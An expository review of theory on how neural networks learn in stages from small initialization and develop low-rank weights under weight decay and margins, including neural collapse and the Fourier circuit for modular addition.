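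Training without a plateau is not necessarily lazy. A linear network that starts with large weights of exactly the required rank can fit the data in one fast exponential drop in loss and still end with low-rank weights. If the initial rank is too low, the loss drops immediately and the plateaus come later. The stages depend on how close the weights start to a path with few effective units, and small initialization is one way to start them close.

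Networks with tanh units are an exception. Near zero, tanh(z) is almost equal to z, so small weights grow as in a linear network and become nearly rank one. But tanh units with proportional weights do not act like a single unit, since tanh(2) is 0.96 and 2 tanh(1) is 1.52. The rank-one weights therefore don't lead training to a one-unit saddle, and Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks generally do not move from saddle to saddle. So a network can have low-rank weights early in training without going on to learn in stages.

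The evidence for the full sequence of stages is uneven. Zhang and colleagues analyze growth only in two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units, and their account of how training then follows the paths is partly heuristic. For ReLU and deep networks, they rely on simulations.

### Alignment and growth

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) developed Alternating Gradient Flows, a method for two-layer networks that start from small weights. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) write in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that the method separates training into slow alignment and rapid growth, and predicts the order, timing and magnitude of successive unit activations.

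The gradient shows why training can alternate like this. Let r(x) be the correct output minus the network's current output. A dormant unit, one with weights near zero, contributes almost nothing to the output, so r hardly changes during a plateau. With the squared error, gradient flow moves each dormant unit uphill on

C(u, v) = average over the data of r(x) · vσ(u·x),

which measures how well the unit's output matches the remaining error. The unit slowly turns towards a direction with a better match and grows as it does so. Since the dormant units barely affect r, each of them does this almost independently of the others.

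Once a ReLU unit has finished turning, if its incoming and outgoing weights have the same size, the unit's size grows exponentially at rate c, where c is its value of C at size 1. Starting from size 0.001, a unit with c = 0.5 reaches size 1 at time 13.8, while a unit with c = 0.25 has reached only 0.03 by then.

Once the faster unit is large, it changes r. The active units adjust together until they fit the data as well as they can, which produces the sudden drop in the loss. The dormant units then respond to the new r. If one of them had aligned with something the active units have just learned, it no longer matches the remaining error and must rotate toward a different direction. This process resembles the greedy low-rank learning that Li and colleagues described for matrices, with nonlinear units in place of rank-one components.

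Alignment also occurs in some deep networks. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) review their earlier proofs for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a power of that number. When the weights of such a network start near zero, they stay small for a long time while their direction approaches a stationary point of the match between the network's output and the targets, although from some starting directions the weights shrink towards zero instead. At the stationary points that matter here, the sizes of each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are proportional, so if one vanishes, so does the other. In the paper's experiments, both vanished for many units, so the weights were sparse at the level of whole units.

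### How long the first plateau lasts

In a deep network, several small layers can weaken the same signal. Rawal and DeWeese consider networks whose first r layers start with weights of size ε and whose other layers start at ordinary size. A chain with one unit per layer shows the effect. If the small weights all equal w and the product of the other weights is κ, then near zero

dw/dt = κΓw^(r−1).

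Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the correct output y times the input x, so it measures how much of the target a linear function of the inputs can detect. With κΓ = 1, growing from 0.001 to 0.1 takes the following times:

| Small layers r | Time to grow from 0.001 to 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 990 |
| 4 | about 500,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese prove the same scaling for networks of any fixed width and depth with smooth activations, under assumptions on the data and the initial weights. The escape time grows like log(1/ε) with two small layers and like ε^(−(r−2)) with r ≥ 3 small layers, and the total depth changes only the constant factor. Two equally deep networks can therefore have very different escape times if one starts with a few small layers and the other with all its layers small.

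The proof adapts a conservation law from linear networks, where the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers never changes. In a nonlinear network, this difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a unit and σ is the activation function. For tanh, this quantity is about −2z³/3 when z is small, which is about −0.0007 at z = 0.1. While the activations stay small, the layers remain nearly balanced and a single number describes their growth.

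The analysis also shows that when the target is a sum of several nonlinear features, a network with one output leaves the first saddle by growing along the single direction E[yx]. This direction combines the features in fixed proportions, so the first drop in the loss need not correspond to any one of them. The features can also partly cancel, which reduces Γ and lengthens the plateau. Across 18 conditions, escape times predicted from Γ had an average error of 0.8%, while predictions that added the features' strengths and ignored their directions were off by 49%.

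The predictions also worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 inputs. Rawal and DeWeese fitted one constant for each r at a single MNIST setting, then predicted escape times for other starting sizes and for CIFAR-10. The predictions closely matched the measured times. However, these experiments test the timing of the first escape and provide little evidence about the structure of a fully trained classifier.

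The theory requires smooth activations, which excludes ReLU. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that in the optimal direction for a deep ReLU network to leave the origin, the largest singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other. This guaranteed ratio grows slowly with depth, reaching 2 in layer 16 and 3 in layer 81. The bound shows a bias towards low rank, but on its own it still permits a fairly high stable rank.

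### Targets that provide intermediate steps

Small initialization allows learning in stages, but the target determines whether each stage provides a signal for the next. Suppose the inputs x₁, …, x_d are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Compare two targets:

- the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
- the parity x₁x₂x₃

Both depend on the same three inputs. For a small unit, the push on the incoming weight wᵢ is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x). Take an activation with σ′(z) ≈ 1 + z + z²/2 near zero. The leading terms are then:

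| Weight | Push from the staircase | Push from the parity |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | w₂w₃ |
| w₂ | w₁ | w₁w₃ |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ | w₁w₂ |

With d = 100 and a weight vector of length 1, a typical initial weight is 0.1. The staircase pushes w₁ with strength 1. As w₁ grows, the push on w₂ rises from 0.1 towards 1, and as w₂ grows, the push on w₃ rises too. Fitting x₁ removes only the first term of the target. The push on w₃ then loses its w₁w₃ part but keeps w₁w₂, and the push on w₂ also remains. Under the parity, all three pushes start at 0.01, and no weight can grow first and strengthen the push on the others.

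This difference affects how much data the network needs. An average over N random examples has an error of roughly 1/√N. With 100 examples the error is about 0.1, small enough to detect a push of strength 1, but reducing it to the parity's 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples. Rawal and DeWeese's quantity Γ equals 1 for the staircase and 0 for the parity, so their escape law doesn't cover the parity. They cite Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) for the finding that two-layer networks move from saddle to saddle when they learn structured targets.

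Extra width can partly replace data. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study a parity of k inputs and define effective width as the number of independent responses needed to approximate those of all the hidden units. If the initial weights are nonnegative, the threshold for detecting the target is

N × effective width ≈ d^(k−1),

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. For k = 3 and d = 100, the right-hand side is 10,000. Ignoring constants, a network with very few distinct units needs about 10,000 examples, while one with 100 of them needs about 100. Singh and colleagues derive this for an idealized learner that receives noisy gradients and cannot change its first layer when all of them are zero. The formula therefore gives a limit on detection and does not predict how long ordinary gradient descent takes.

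Once the three inputs are known, a few tanh units can represent the parity for any d. So a target that needs only a few units can still be slow to learn. The number of effective units describes the solutions that training passes through, but predicting the order of learning also requires the correlations between the target and the inputs.

### Low rank in nonlinear networks

Under strong assumptions about the data, one can derive a low-rank result for nonlinear networks without tracking any saddles. The result applies to a two-layer network with fixed outgoing weights and leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative inputs by a small positive slope instead of setting them to zero. The labels are +1 and −1, and all the training inputs are at right angles to one another. Training on an example therefore changes a unit's response to that example only. The response rises if the label and the unit's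 outgoing weight have the same sign, and falls otherwise. Because the slope is never zero, the response keeps moving until it is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

From then on, every unit with a positive outgoing weight has positive responses to the positive examples and negative responses to the negative ones, and units with negative outgoing weights have the opposite pattern. Units within each group receive the same update up to scale, so each group adds a matrix of rank one, and the total change from this point on has rank at most two. The logistic loss keeps falling as the score for the correct class rises, so the weights grow without limit and the part of the weights from before this point becomes negligible. A 100 × 100 matrix of random weights has a stable rank of about 25, but training brings it down to two or less.

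If the inputs are only nearly orthogonal, the argument holds only if each example's effect on itself outweighs the combined effect of all the others. Frei and colleagues (2023) study this kind of data, and Kumar and Haupt list their work among the theoretical results for shallow networks that favour low-complexity solutions. Typical image data is far from meeting this condition. At most d inputs can be exactly orthogonal in d dimensions, but MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each.

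Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, allow less orderly data and study the gradient instead of the final weights. In a two-layer network, each example adds to the first-layer gradient a product of its error, its input and the slopes σ′ of the hidden units. If each unit had the same slope on every example, the sum would have rank one, meaning that all the units would move along the same combination of inputs. The slopes vary across examples, but if the inputs vary unusually strongly along one direction, much of the variation in slope depends on each input's component along that direction and adds a second rank-one part to the gradient.

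Sonthalia and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs with one such direction, whose strength is n^ν for n training examples. For smooth activations and weights independent of the data, as at the start of training, they prove that the gradient is close to rank one when ν is below 1/4 and close to rank two when ν is between 1/4 and 1/2. Both results need further conditions on the weights and the spread of the inputs, and the rank-two result also needs the errors to line up suitably with the variation in the slopes. When ν is above 1/2, the gradient can again be close to rank one, now aligned with the dominant input direction. In experiments with 750 examples and 1,000 input dimensions, one of the gradient's singular values stood out at ν = 1/8 and two stood out at ν = 3/8. The inputs varied about 2.5 times as much along the dominant direction as along any other at ν = 1/8, and about 12 times as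 much at ν = 3/8.

The dominant direction of the gradient may reflect the inputs more than the target, especially with ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. Compared with smooth activations, ReLU suppressed the part of the gradient that depends on the errors and strengthened the part along the dominant input direction.

A low-rank gradient also doesn't guarantee low-rank weights. Fifty updates of rank two can add up to a matrix of rank 100 if their directions keep changing. The leaky ReLU argument avoids this because the two groups of units remain the same for the rest of training. Sonthalia and colleagues' theorem describes individual gradients, so it doesn't guarantee that the weights stay low-rank over a whole run.

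### After the first saddle

Kumar and Haupt extend the analysis of alignment from the origin to later saddles of homogeneous networks at which some hidden units are active and the rest have zero incoming and outgoing weights. They prove that if the weights start close enough to such a saddle, they stay near it for a long time, while those that are zero at the saddle remain small and converge in direction. Alignment can therefore happen again once part of the network is active.

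In experiments, gradient descent left one of these saddles and then approached another with a similar pattern of zero units, while the pattern that had formed among the small weights persisted. Kumar and Haupt could not prove this, and they describe saddle-to-saddle learning over the whole course of training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* likewise proves properties of the first escape but only suggests that the later stages follow.

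Rawal and DeWeese's method is hard to apply after the first escape, partly because the network is no longer nearly linear. The method needs all the signals in the network to be small, but by then some directions have grown while others may still be tiny. The nonlinear parts of the target can then make those remaining directions grow, possibly after further delays. Networks with several outputs add another complication, because E[yx] becomes a matrix and several directions may compete from the start.

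Kumar and Haupt also turned the hypothesis into a training algorithm, Neuron Pursuit. It starts with one neuron in each layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with carefully chosen weights, and trains again. Their experiments show that a network can learn this way, but not that ordinary training of a full-width network follows the same steps.

Larger initial weights make the stages harder to see. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, increasing the initial weights shortened the plateaus because training passed farther from the saddles. At intermediate sizes, the networks still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity, even though most of the steps in the loss curve had disappeared.

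## What weight decay and margins imply about the end of training

In the two-layer linear network, low rank was only temporary, because with enough time training learned even the weakest mode. Weight decay can make it permanent. It adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so each step also shrinks the weights a little. Under the assumptions of Saxe and colleagues, the strengths p and q of a mode in the two layers now follow

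τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) − λp,  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq) − λq.

The difference p² − q², which was constant without decay, now shrinks as e^(−2λt/τ), so the layers become balanced even if they start with different strengths. Once p = q, the strength a = pq of the mode in the whole network follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − λ − a).

A mode with s above λ ends at strength s − λ, and a mode with s below λ shrinks to zero. With λ = 0.3, the modes with s = 4, 1 and 0.25 end at 3.7, 0.7 and 0. The trained network therefore has rank two, although its data have rank three. This calculation follows training to its end point, but it still requires whitened inputs and aligned weights.

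### The cost of a singular value

For deeper networks, it is easier to start from the end point and ask which weights are cheapest. Suppose that L layers multiply a signal by w₁, …, w_L and the product has to equal s. The average of the squares w₁², …, w_L² is at least their geometric mean, s^(2/L), and equals it when all the layers have the same strength. The smallest possible penalty is therefore λ times

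(L/2) s^(2/L).

The minimum weight decay penalty for a whole matrix is the sum of this expression over its singular values. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) gives this as a known result about matrix products, so unaligned layers can't produce the same matrix with a smaller penalty.

At depth 2, the singular values (1, 1) and (2, 0) both cost 2. At depth 4, they cost 4 and about 2.83, so the penalty favours the matrix of rank one. At depth 1 the preference is reversed, with costs of 1 and 2. As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every positive s, and the total cost approaches L/2 times the rank. At depth 2 the cost is the nuclear norm, which training without decay does not minimize in general. (Attention layers also contain products of two matrices, so the same cost applies to them.)

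This shows which weights are optimal, not which weights training reaches. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, note that they know of no guarantee that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest norm. A single mode in a four-layer network shows how it can fail. With s = 1, λ = 0.01 and the same strength w in every layer,

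τ dw/dt = w(w²(1 − w⁴) − λ).

Starting from w = 0.2, the mode grows until its total strength is about 0.99. Starting from w = 0.05, it shrinks to zero and stays there, even though the regularized loss is 0.5 at zero and about 0.02 at the other end point. A small initialization can therefore prevent a deep network with weight decay from learning. Too much decay has a similar effect. In the experiments of *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), the rank of the weight matrices fell as decay increased, until the weights collapsed.

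### Rank for nonlinear functions

A nonlinear network has no single matrix whose singular values we could add up. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, instead defines the representation cost R(f) of a function f as the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network of depth L can compute it. For linear functions, R(f)/L tends to the rank as L grows. For fully connected networks with ReLU or similar activations, Jacot proves that the limit lies between two nonlinear versions of rank:

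- The Jacobian rank is the largest number of independent directions in which the output can move when the input changes slightly.
- The bottleneck rank is the smallest k such that one function can compress the input to k numbers and another can compute the output from them.

The upper bound holds because a very deep network can use a few layers to compress the input to k numbers, a few to compute the output from them, and all the layers in between just to copy them. Each copying layer adds k to the sum of squared weights, so copying dominates the total as L grows. The two ranks agree for many functions, and Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank.

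However, a nonlinear function that fits the data can have too low a rank. A function of bottleneck rank one can fit any finite training set by projecting the inputs onto a line where no two coincide, then mapping that line to a curve through the correct outputs. If the network is deep enough, the solution with the lowest regularized loss therefore has a rank of approximately one, even if the data came from a function of rank four.

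This shortcut requires larger weights as the dataset grows. If the true function has rank k, a curve through N of its outputs has a length of order N^(1−1/k). For k = 2, a hundred times as many examples make the curve ten times as long, so the function needs steeper slopes and therefore larger weights. Jacot concludes that the optimal network should have the true rank over a range of depths, and that this range should be wider for larger datasets. In one experiment, a 13-layer network learned a function of rank four from 500 examples with 50 inputs each. The activations in its middle layers had a rank of about four, and those layers did little more than copy their inputs.

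Jacot never saw gradient descent reach a solution whose rank was too low, even in very deep networks, and suggests that training stops at one of many local minima instead. So the theorem about the optimum gives the wrong rank for the very deep networks that training produces.

### Small batches

*Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) derives a limit on the rank of weight matrices from the training rule, without assuming that training reaches an optimum. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a small random batch of B examples. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is a column (the loss gradient at the layer's output) times a row (the layer's input), so it has rank one. A batch therefore changes the weights by a matrix of rank at most B.

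Weight decay gradually erases the older changes. If the changes from more than n steps ago have become negligible, the weight matrix is close to a sum of n matrices, each of rank at most B, and this sum has rank at most nB.

The penalty in this paper is λ times the sum of the squared weights, without the factor ½. With learning rate μ, each step therefore multiplies the old weights by 1 − 2μλ. The theorem assumes that the ratio of the matrix's norms at successive steps tends to 1. Late in training, the matrix divided by its norm is then within ε of a matrix of rank at most

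B ln(2/ε) / (2μλ).

With a learning rate of μ = 0.1, weight decay of λ = 0.0005 and a batch size of B = 16, a step's contribution takes about 46,000 further steps to fall to 1% of its original size (or 92,000 if the penalty includes the ½). With ε = 0.01, the bound on the rank is about 848,000. A layer of width 1,000 can't have a rank above 1,000 anyway, so the bound adds no constraint. Even with a batch size of one, it would be about 53,000. For a convolutional layer, the bound is larger by a factor equal to the number of image patches to which the layer applies its filters. The bound also grows if the learning rate falls, as it usually does towards the end of training.

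Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. To show that it can still be informative, they trained a network of width 10,000 with B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. At ε = 0.3 the bound is about 7,100, which is below the width. But the weight decay was 16 times as strong as in the example above, and an approximation with an error of 30% of the matrix's norm is poor.

The bound is loose because it counts every gradient as if it pointed in a new direction, and real gradients often repeat directions. The qualitative predictions did better in experiments with ResNet-18, a standard image network. The rank fell with smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger decay, and batch size had little effect without decay. The argument therefore identifies a plausible cause of low rank but can't predict how low the rank will be.

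### What a stationary point implies

If training settles at a stationary point, weight decay gives an exact equation for every weight matrix W. The pull of the penalty must balance the pull of the data, so λW = −G, where G is the gradient of the loss without the penalty. Let h be the layer's input on one example and g the loss gradient at the layer's output. Then

λW = −average of g hᵀ.

The layer therefore ignores every direction in which its training inputs have no component. Without decay, the random initial weights in those directions would remain. In a linear network with K outputs, the vectors g for all examples are combinations of the same K vectors, so each layer has rank at most K, however wide it is. This limit doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because different units are active on different examples.

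Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, multiply both sides by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀg is the loss gradient at the layer's input, so

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of (loss gradient at the layer's input) hᵀ.

The eigenvectors of WᵀW are the input directions that the layer amplifies, and the eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W.

A single mode of the two-layer linear network gives a quick check. With s = 1 and λ = 0.1, the mode ends at strength p² = 0.9, so the network's output is too small by 0.1x, where x is the input. The loss gradient with respect to the input is therefore −0.1 × 0.9 × x, and its average product with x is −0.09. Dividing by −λ = −0.1 gives 0.9, which matches p². Without the remaining error, nothing would stop the weights from shrinking.

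The theorem holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, including layers in transformers, and it makes no assumption about the data. But the right-hand side also depends on the trained network, so the theorem doesn't derive the weights from the data. It also assumes that training becomes stationary. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) shows that the gradient tends to zero under gradient flow, given some regularity conditions. With a fixed step size and random batches, though, the weights can keep fluctuating.

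Boix-Adsera and colleagues tested the equation on ReLU networks with five hidden layers, trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Its two sides were highly correlated at the end of training, but on CIFAR-10 the correlation was low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so the theorem does little to explain how the features develop.

### The neural feature ansatz

The neural feature ansatz, which Simon and colleagues count among the "simple empirical laws" of deep learning, also concerns WᵀW. Radhakrishnan and co-workers proposed it in an earlier paper. According to the ansatz, WᵀW is proportional to some power of

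average of (output gradient at the layer's input)(the same gradient)ᵀ.

This matrix measures how sensitive the output is to each direction of the layer's input. Computing it requires neither the labels nor λ.

In linear networks, the ansatz follows from balance between the layers. If a mode has strength 8 in a balanced three-layer network, each layer contributes a factor of 2, so the corresponding eigenvalue of W₁ᵀW₁ is 4. The output gradient has size 8 along this direction, so the sensitivity matrix has an eigenvalue of 64, whose cube root is 4. For depth L, the power that matches the first layer is 1/L. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that this relation holds throughout gradient flow if the layers start balanced. If they start unbalanced, weight decay makes it hold in the long run. Unlike the Features at Convergence Theorem,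 these proofs cover the path of training, but only for linear networks.

With nonlinear activations, the ansatz can fail even if the network fits its data almost perfectly. Boix-Adsera and colleagues built an example with four inputs and the target 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Almost every training input is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the rest are random. At (1, 1, 0, 0), changing x₃ or x₄ slightly doesn't affect the output, so the sensitivity matrix mostly reflects x₁ and x₂. But x₃x₄ matters far more on the rare random inputs, which the network must also fit, so most of the weight goes to x₃ and x₄. In a trained network, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the ansatz's prediction was below 0.068, compared with 0.994 for the Features at Convergence Theorem's prediction.

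On ordinary data the two formulas agree much better, although the theorem's formula generally fitted more closely at the end of training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also used each formula in a recursive feature machine, an algorithm that repeatedly fits a simple predictor, computes from it which input directions matter, and rescales the inputs accordingly. Across 120 small tabular datasets, the average test accuracy was 85.2% with the theorem's formula, 85.1% with the ansatz and 83.7% without rescaling. On parities of up to four out of 50 inputs, both versions found the relevant inputs. An algorithm that applies the stationarity condition repeatedly can therefore find useful features, but this doesn't show that gradient descent finds them in the same way.

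Radhakrishnan and colleagues connect the ansatz to the penalty on singular values. For linear predictors, they prove that a recursive feature machine stops at stationary points of such a penalty. With a suitable choice of the power in the formula, the penalty on each singular value s is essentially s^(2/L), for any depth L of at least 2.

### Neural collapse

Classifiers that train long after they fit their data often develop a very regular structure in the last layer, which Papyan, Han and Donoho named neural collapse in 2020. It has four parts:

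- The activations of all training examples in a class converge to the same point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as far apart as possible. For three classes they form an equilateral triangle, and for ten classes the angles are about 96°.
- The last layer's weights for each class point in the same direction as the class mean.
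- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

The structure has low rank, because the means of K classes span only K − 1 dimensions around their average.

Most proofs use the unconstrained features model, which discards the inputs and all the earlier layers and treats the last-layer activations H as free parameters. The justification is that a large network is flexible enough to map each training example to any activation vector. Weight decay applies to both H and the last weight matrix W.

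With squared error and no offsets, the result follows from the penalty that weight decay puts on a singular value at depth 2. The product WH has to match a matrix Y of labels, with a 1 for the correct class of each example and 0 elsewhere. If the classes have equal size, Y has K equal singular values. Decay lowers them all by the same amount, so the best WH is a slightly shrunken copy of Y. Splitting this copy into two factors with the smallest penalty gives all examples of a class the same activations, and gives different classes perpendicular activations of equal length. Subtracting the overall average turns the perpendicular directions into the equal-angle arrangement. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the average drops out by itself, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the loss.

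In this model, collapse is optimal, and training can be expected to reach it. According to Garrod and Keating, earlier work showed that every stationary point is either a global minimum or a saddle with a downhill direction. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) give another derivation, which they call informal, that doesn't need weight decay. If W and H start small, gradient flow keeps them nearly balanced, so they end with the same rank as the labels.

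The model leaves out the inputs, so collapse follows from the labels alone. The model therefore can't explain which properties of an image the earlier layers detect, or predict whether new images will also land near their class means.

### When a lower rank beats collapse

*Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) credits Rangamani and colleagues with the first measurements of collapse in earlier layers. Theorists study this by putting several weight matrices after the free activations. The weight-decay penalty on each singular value then grows more slowly with its size, so the collapsed solution, with its K or K − 1 equal singular values, has a relatively high total penalty.

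An example with ten classes, one example per class and no nonlinearity shows the trade-off. Suppose that the correct score must exceed the best wrong score by 10 on every example. Neural collapse achieves this with nine singular values of 10. A cheaper arrangement in rank puts the classes in five pairs and gives each pair one direction, with its two classes at opposite ends, which takes five singular values of 20. One can even space all ten classes evenly around a circle, so that the rank is only two. But neighbouring classes are then close together, and keeping the gap at 10 requires two singular values of about 262. The penalties, in units of λ, are:

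| Matrices in the product | Collapse (rank 9) | Pairs (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 524 |
| 3 | 63 | 55 | 123 |
| 5 | 57 | 41 | 46 |
| 8 | 64 | 42 | 32 |

Collapse is optimal only for a product of two matrices, the original unconstrained features model. Garrod and Keating prove a general version of this result for cross-entropy loss and linear layers. With two weight matrices after the free activations, collapse is not optimal for six or more classes. With three or more weight matrices, it is not optimal for four or more classes. If weight decay is weak enough, at most two singular values of the best solution remain significant as depth increases, regardless of the number of classes.

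Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, had already shown that lower-rank solutions can have lower regularized loss than neural collapse in ReLU networks trained with squared error. In their ten-class example, the network has to output ten linearly independent label vectors, which a linear network of rank five could not do. They draw five points and treat each of the ten lines between them as a class. In the intermediate layers, each class activates only the two coordinates for the ends of its line, so the ten classes fit into five dimensions.

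The last ReLU then raises the rank to ten. One of its units, for example, gives points 1 and 2 a weight of −1 and the other three points a weight of +1. Before the ReLU, this unit's value is −2 for the line between points 1 and 2, 0 for lines that contain just one of those points, and 2 for the three remaining lines. The ReLU changes the −2 to 0. With one such unit for each pair of points, the ten classes become linearly independent. Súkeník and colleagues prove that this type of solution has a lower loss than collapse with three layers and at least ten classes, or with four or more layers and at least six classes.

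The other main property of neural collapse still holds in the same model. Every optimal solution gives all examples of a class the same last-layer activations, since differences within a class would only increase the training objective.

Gradient descent often found the lower-rank solutions. With ten classes, four layers and free activations, the intermediate ranks ended between 5 and 8, and some runs reached the five-point construction exactly. Súkeník and colleagues also trained ResNet20, another image network, with five fully connected layers at the end and ordinary weight decay on all the weights. Full collapse would give the class means rank 10, but in the third of these layers they had rank 8 or 9 on CIFAR-10 and between 5 and 7 on MNIST. These runs used strong weight decay, and on CIFAR-10 the rank fell below 10 only when the decay was strong.

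With weak decay or very wide layers, training often ended in full collapse even though better solutions existed. To explain this, Garrod and Keating prove that in their linear model with weak decay, some collapsed solutions are stationary points with no direction in which the loss curves downwards, so gradient descent can settle there. They also show that as the network gets wider, the set of collapsed solutions gains dimensions faster than the sets of lower-rank solutions, which may make collapsed solutions easier to find. This second argument is a heuristic, since the dimension of a set of solutions doesn't determine how often training reaches it.

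### Margins without weight decay

Training can similarly favor small norms in classifiers without weight decay. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, its weights grow without limit under cross-entropy, as they did under the logistic loss in the leaky ReLU example. Theorists therefore study the direction of the weights and ignore their length.

In a homogeneous network, where larger weights scale up the scores, two examples might have margins of 0.5 and 0.4 when the weights have length 1. After the weights grow enough to multiply the scores by 100, the gaps between right and wrong scores are 50 and 40. The losses on these examples are about e^(−50) and e^(−40), so the second example contributes about 22,000 times as much to the loss as the first. Nearly all the remaining gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margin, and it turns the weights in a direction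 that increases that margin.

Lyu and Li proved a general result of this kind for homogeneous networks. Once the loss is low enough, a smoothed version of the smallest margin never decreases under gradient flow. If the direction of the weights converges, its limit is a stationary point of the margin-maximization problem. The theorem assumes that the network already classifies every training example correctly, and the stationary point may not have the largest possible margin.

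Maximizing the margin for a fixed norm is equivalent to minimizing the norm while keeping every gap at 1 or more. This again minimizes the sum of the squared weights, so the depth-dependent penalty on singular values applies here. The stationarity condition is also similar. With two classes, it makes each fully connected weight matrix a weighted sum of rank-one matrices, one for each example with the smallest margin. If 30 examples have that margin, each of these weight matrices has rank at most 30.

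Stronger results exist for simpler networks. Galanti and colleagues cite a proof that every layer of a linear network with one output converges in direction to a rank-one matrix if a linear function can separate the two classes. The same result has been proved for the extra linear layers at the top of some ReLU networks. Theorists have also used margins to derive sparse weights in diagonal networks and the algebraic structure of networks that learn modular addition.

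Jacot's experiments fit the idea that cross-entropy acts like weight decay. In a two-dimensional problem with four classes, two-layer networks produced points where three classes met, but nine-layer networks did not. This is expected from a function of bottleneck rank one, because a point on a line can border at most two classes. Adding explicit weight decay made little difference at either depth.

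The margin theorems describe a limit that practical training may not approach. For a linear classifier whose direction is already right and whose margin is 1, the length r of the weights follows dr/dt = e^(−r), so it grows only logarithmically with time. It reaches 10 at about t = 22,000 and 20 at about t = 490 million. Many practical networks are also not homogeneous, because they have offsets in their hidden layers or connections that skip layers.

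## Modular addition: comparing derivations with a circuit found in trained networks

Very different circuits can have the same ranks and margins. Modular addition allows a more detailed comparison, because researchers know which circuit small networks learn for it and have tried to derive that circuit in several ways. The task is to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 7, the correct output for the inputs 5 and 4 is 2. Each number is usually given to the network as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 in the position for that number and zeros elsewhere, so the encoding doesn't show that 5 comes after 4.

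### The circuit in a small transformer

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for p = 113. (In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention moves information between positions in the input, then an ordinary hidden layer processes it.) The network soon fitted its training pairs but answered the other pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay researchers call grokking.

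The network's first matrix turns each number a into cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113) for a few values of k. This places the numbers on a circle, which they go around k times as a runs from 0 to 112. The attention and hidden layers multiply these waves to get the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/113, using identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. The output matrix then gives each candidate answer c a score close to a weighted sum of

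cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the values of k in use. Every term is largest when c is correct.

The number k is the frequency of the wave, and there are 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113, because k and 113 − k give the same wave. The trained network relied on only five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). A sixth appeared in the first matrix, but the later layers made little use of it.

These five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the scores, and 433 of the 512 hidden units closely followed a formula with a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network to check that the waves cause its answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%. The matrix from the hidden units to the scores had a rank of about ten, with one cosine and one sine direction for each frequency. Removing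 those ten directions from the hidden activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

The output matrix has low rank, and most of the hidden units fall into groups that each handle one frequency. The weights are sparse when written as sums of waves, but not in the usual coordinates, where a cosine is nonzero almost everywhere.

### Why use more than one frequency?

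A single frequency already gives the correct answer the highest score, but some wrong answers come close. For p = 7, adding the cosines for more frequencies widens the gap:

| Frequencies | Correct answer | Best wrong answer | Gap per frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.17 |

With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5. Multiplying a wrong answer's error by 1, 2 and 3 gives 1, 2 and 3 in some order, up to sign, so the sum always contains the same three cosines.

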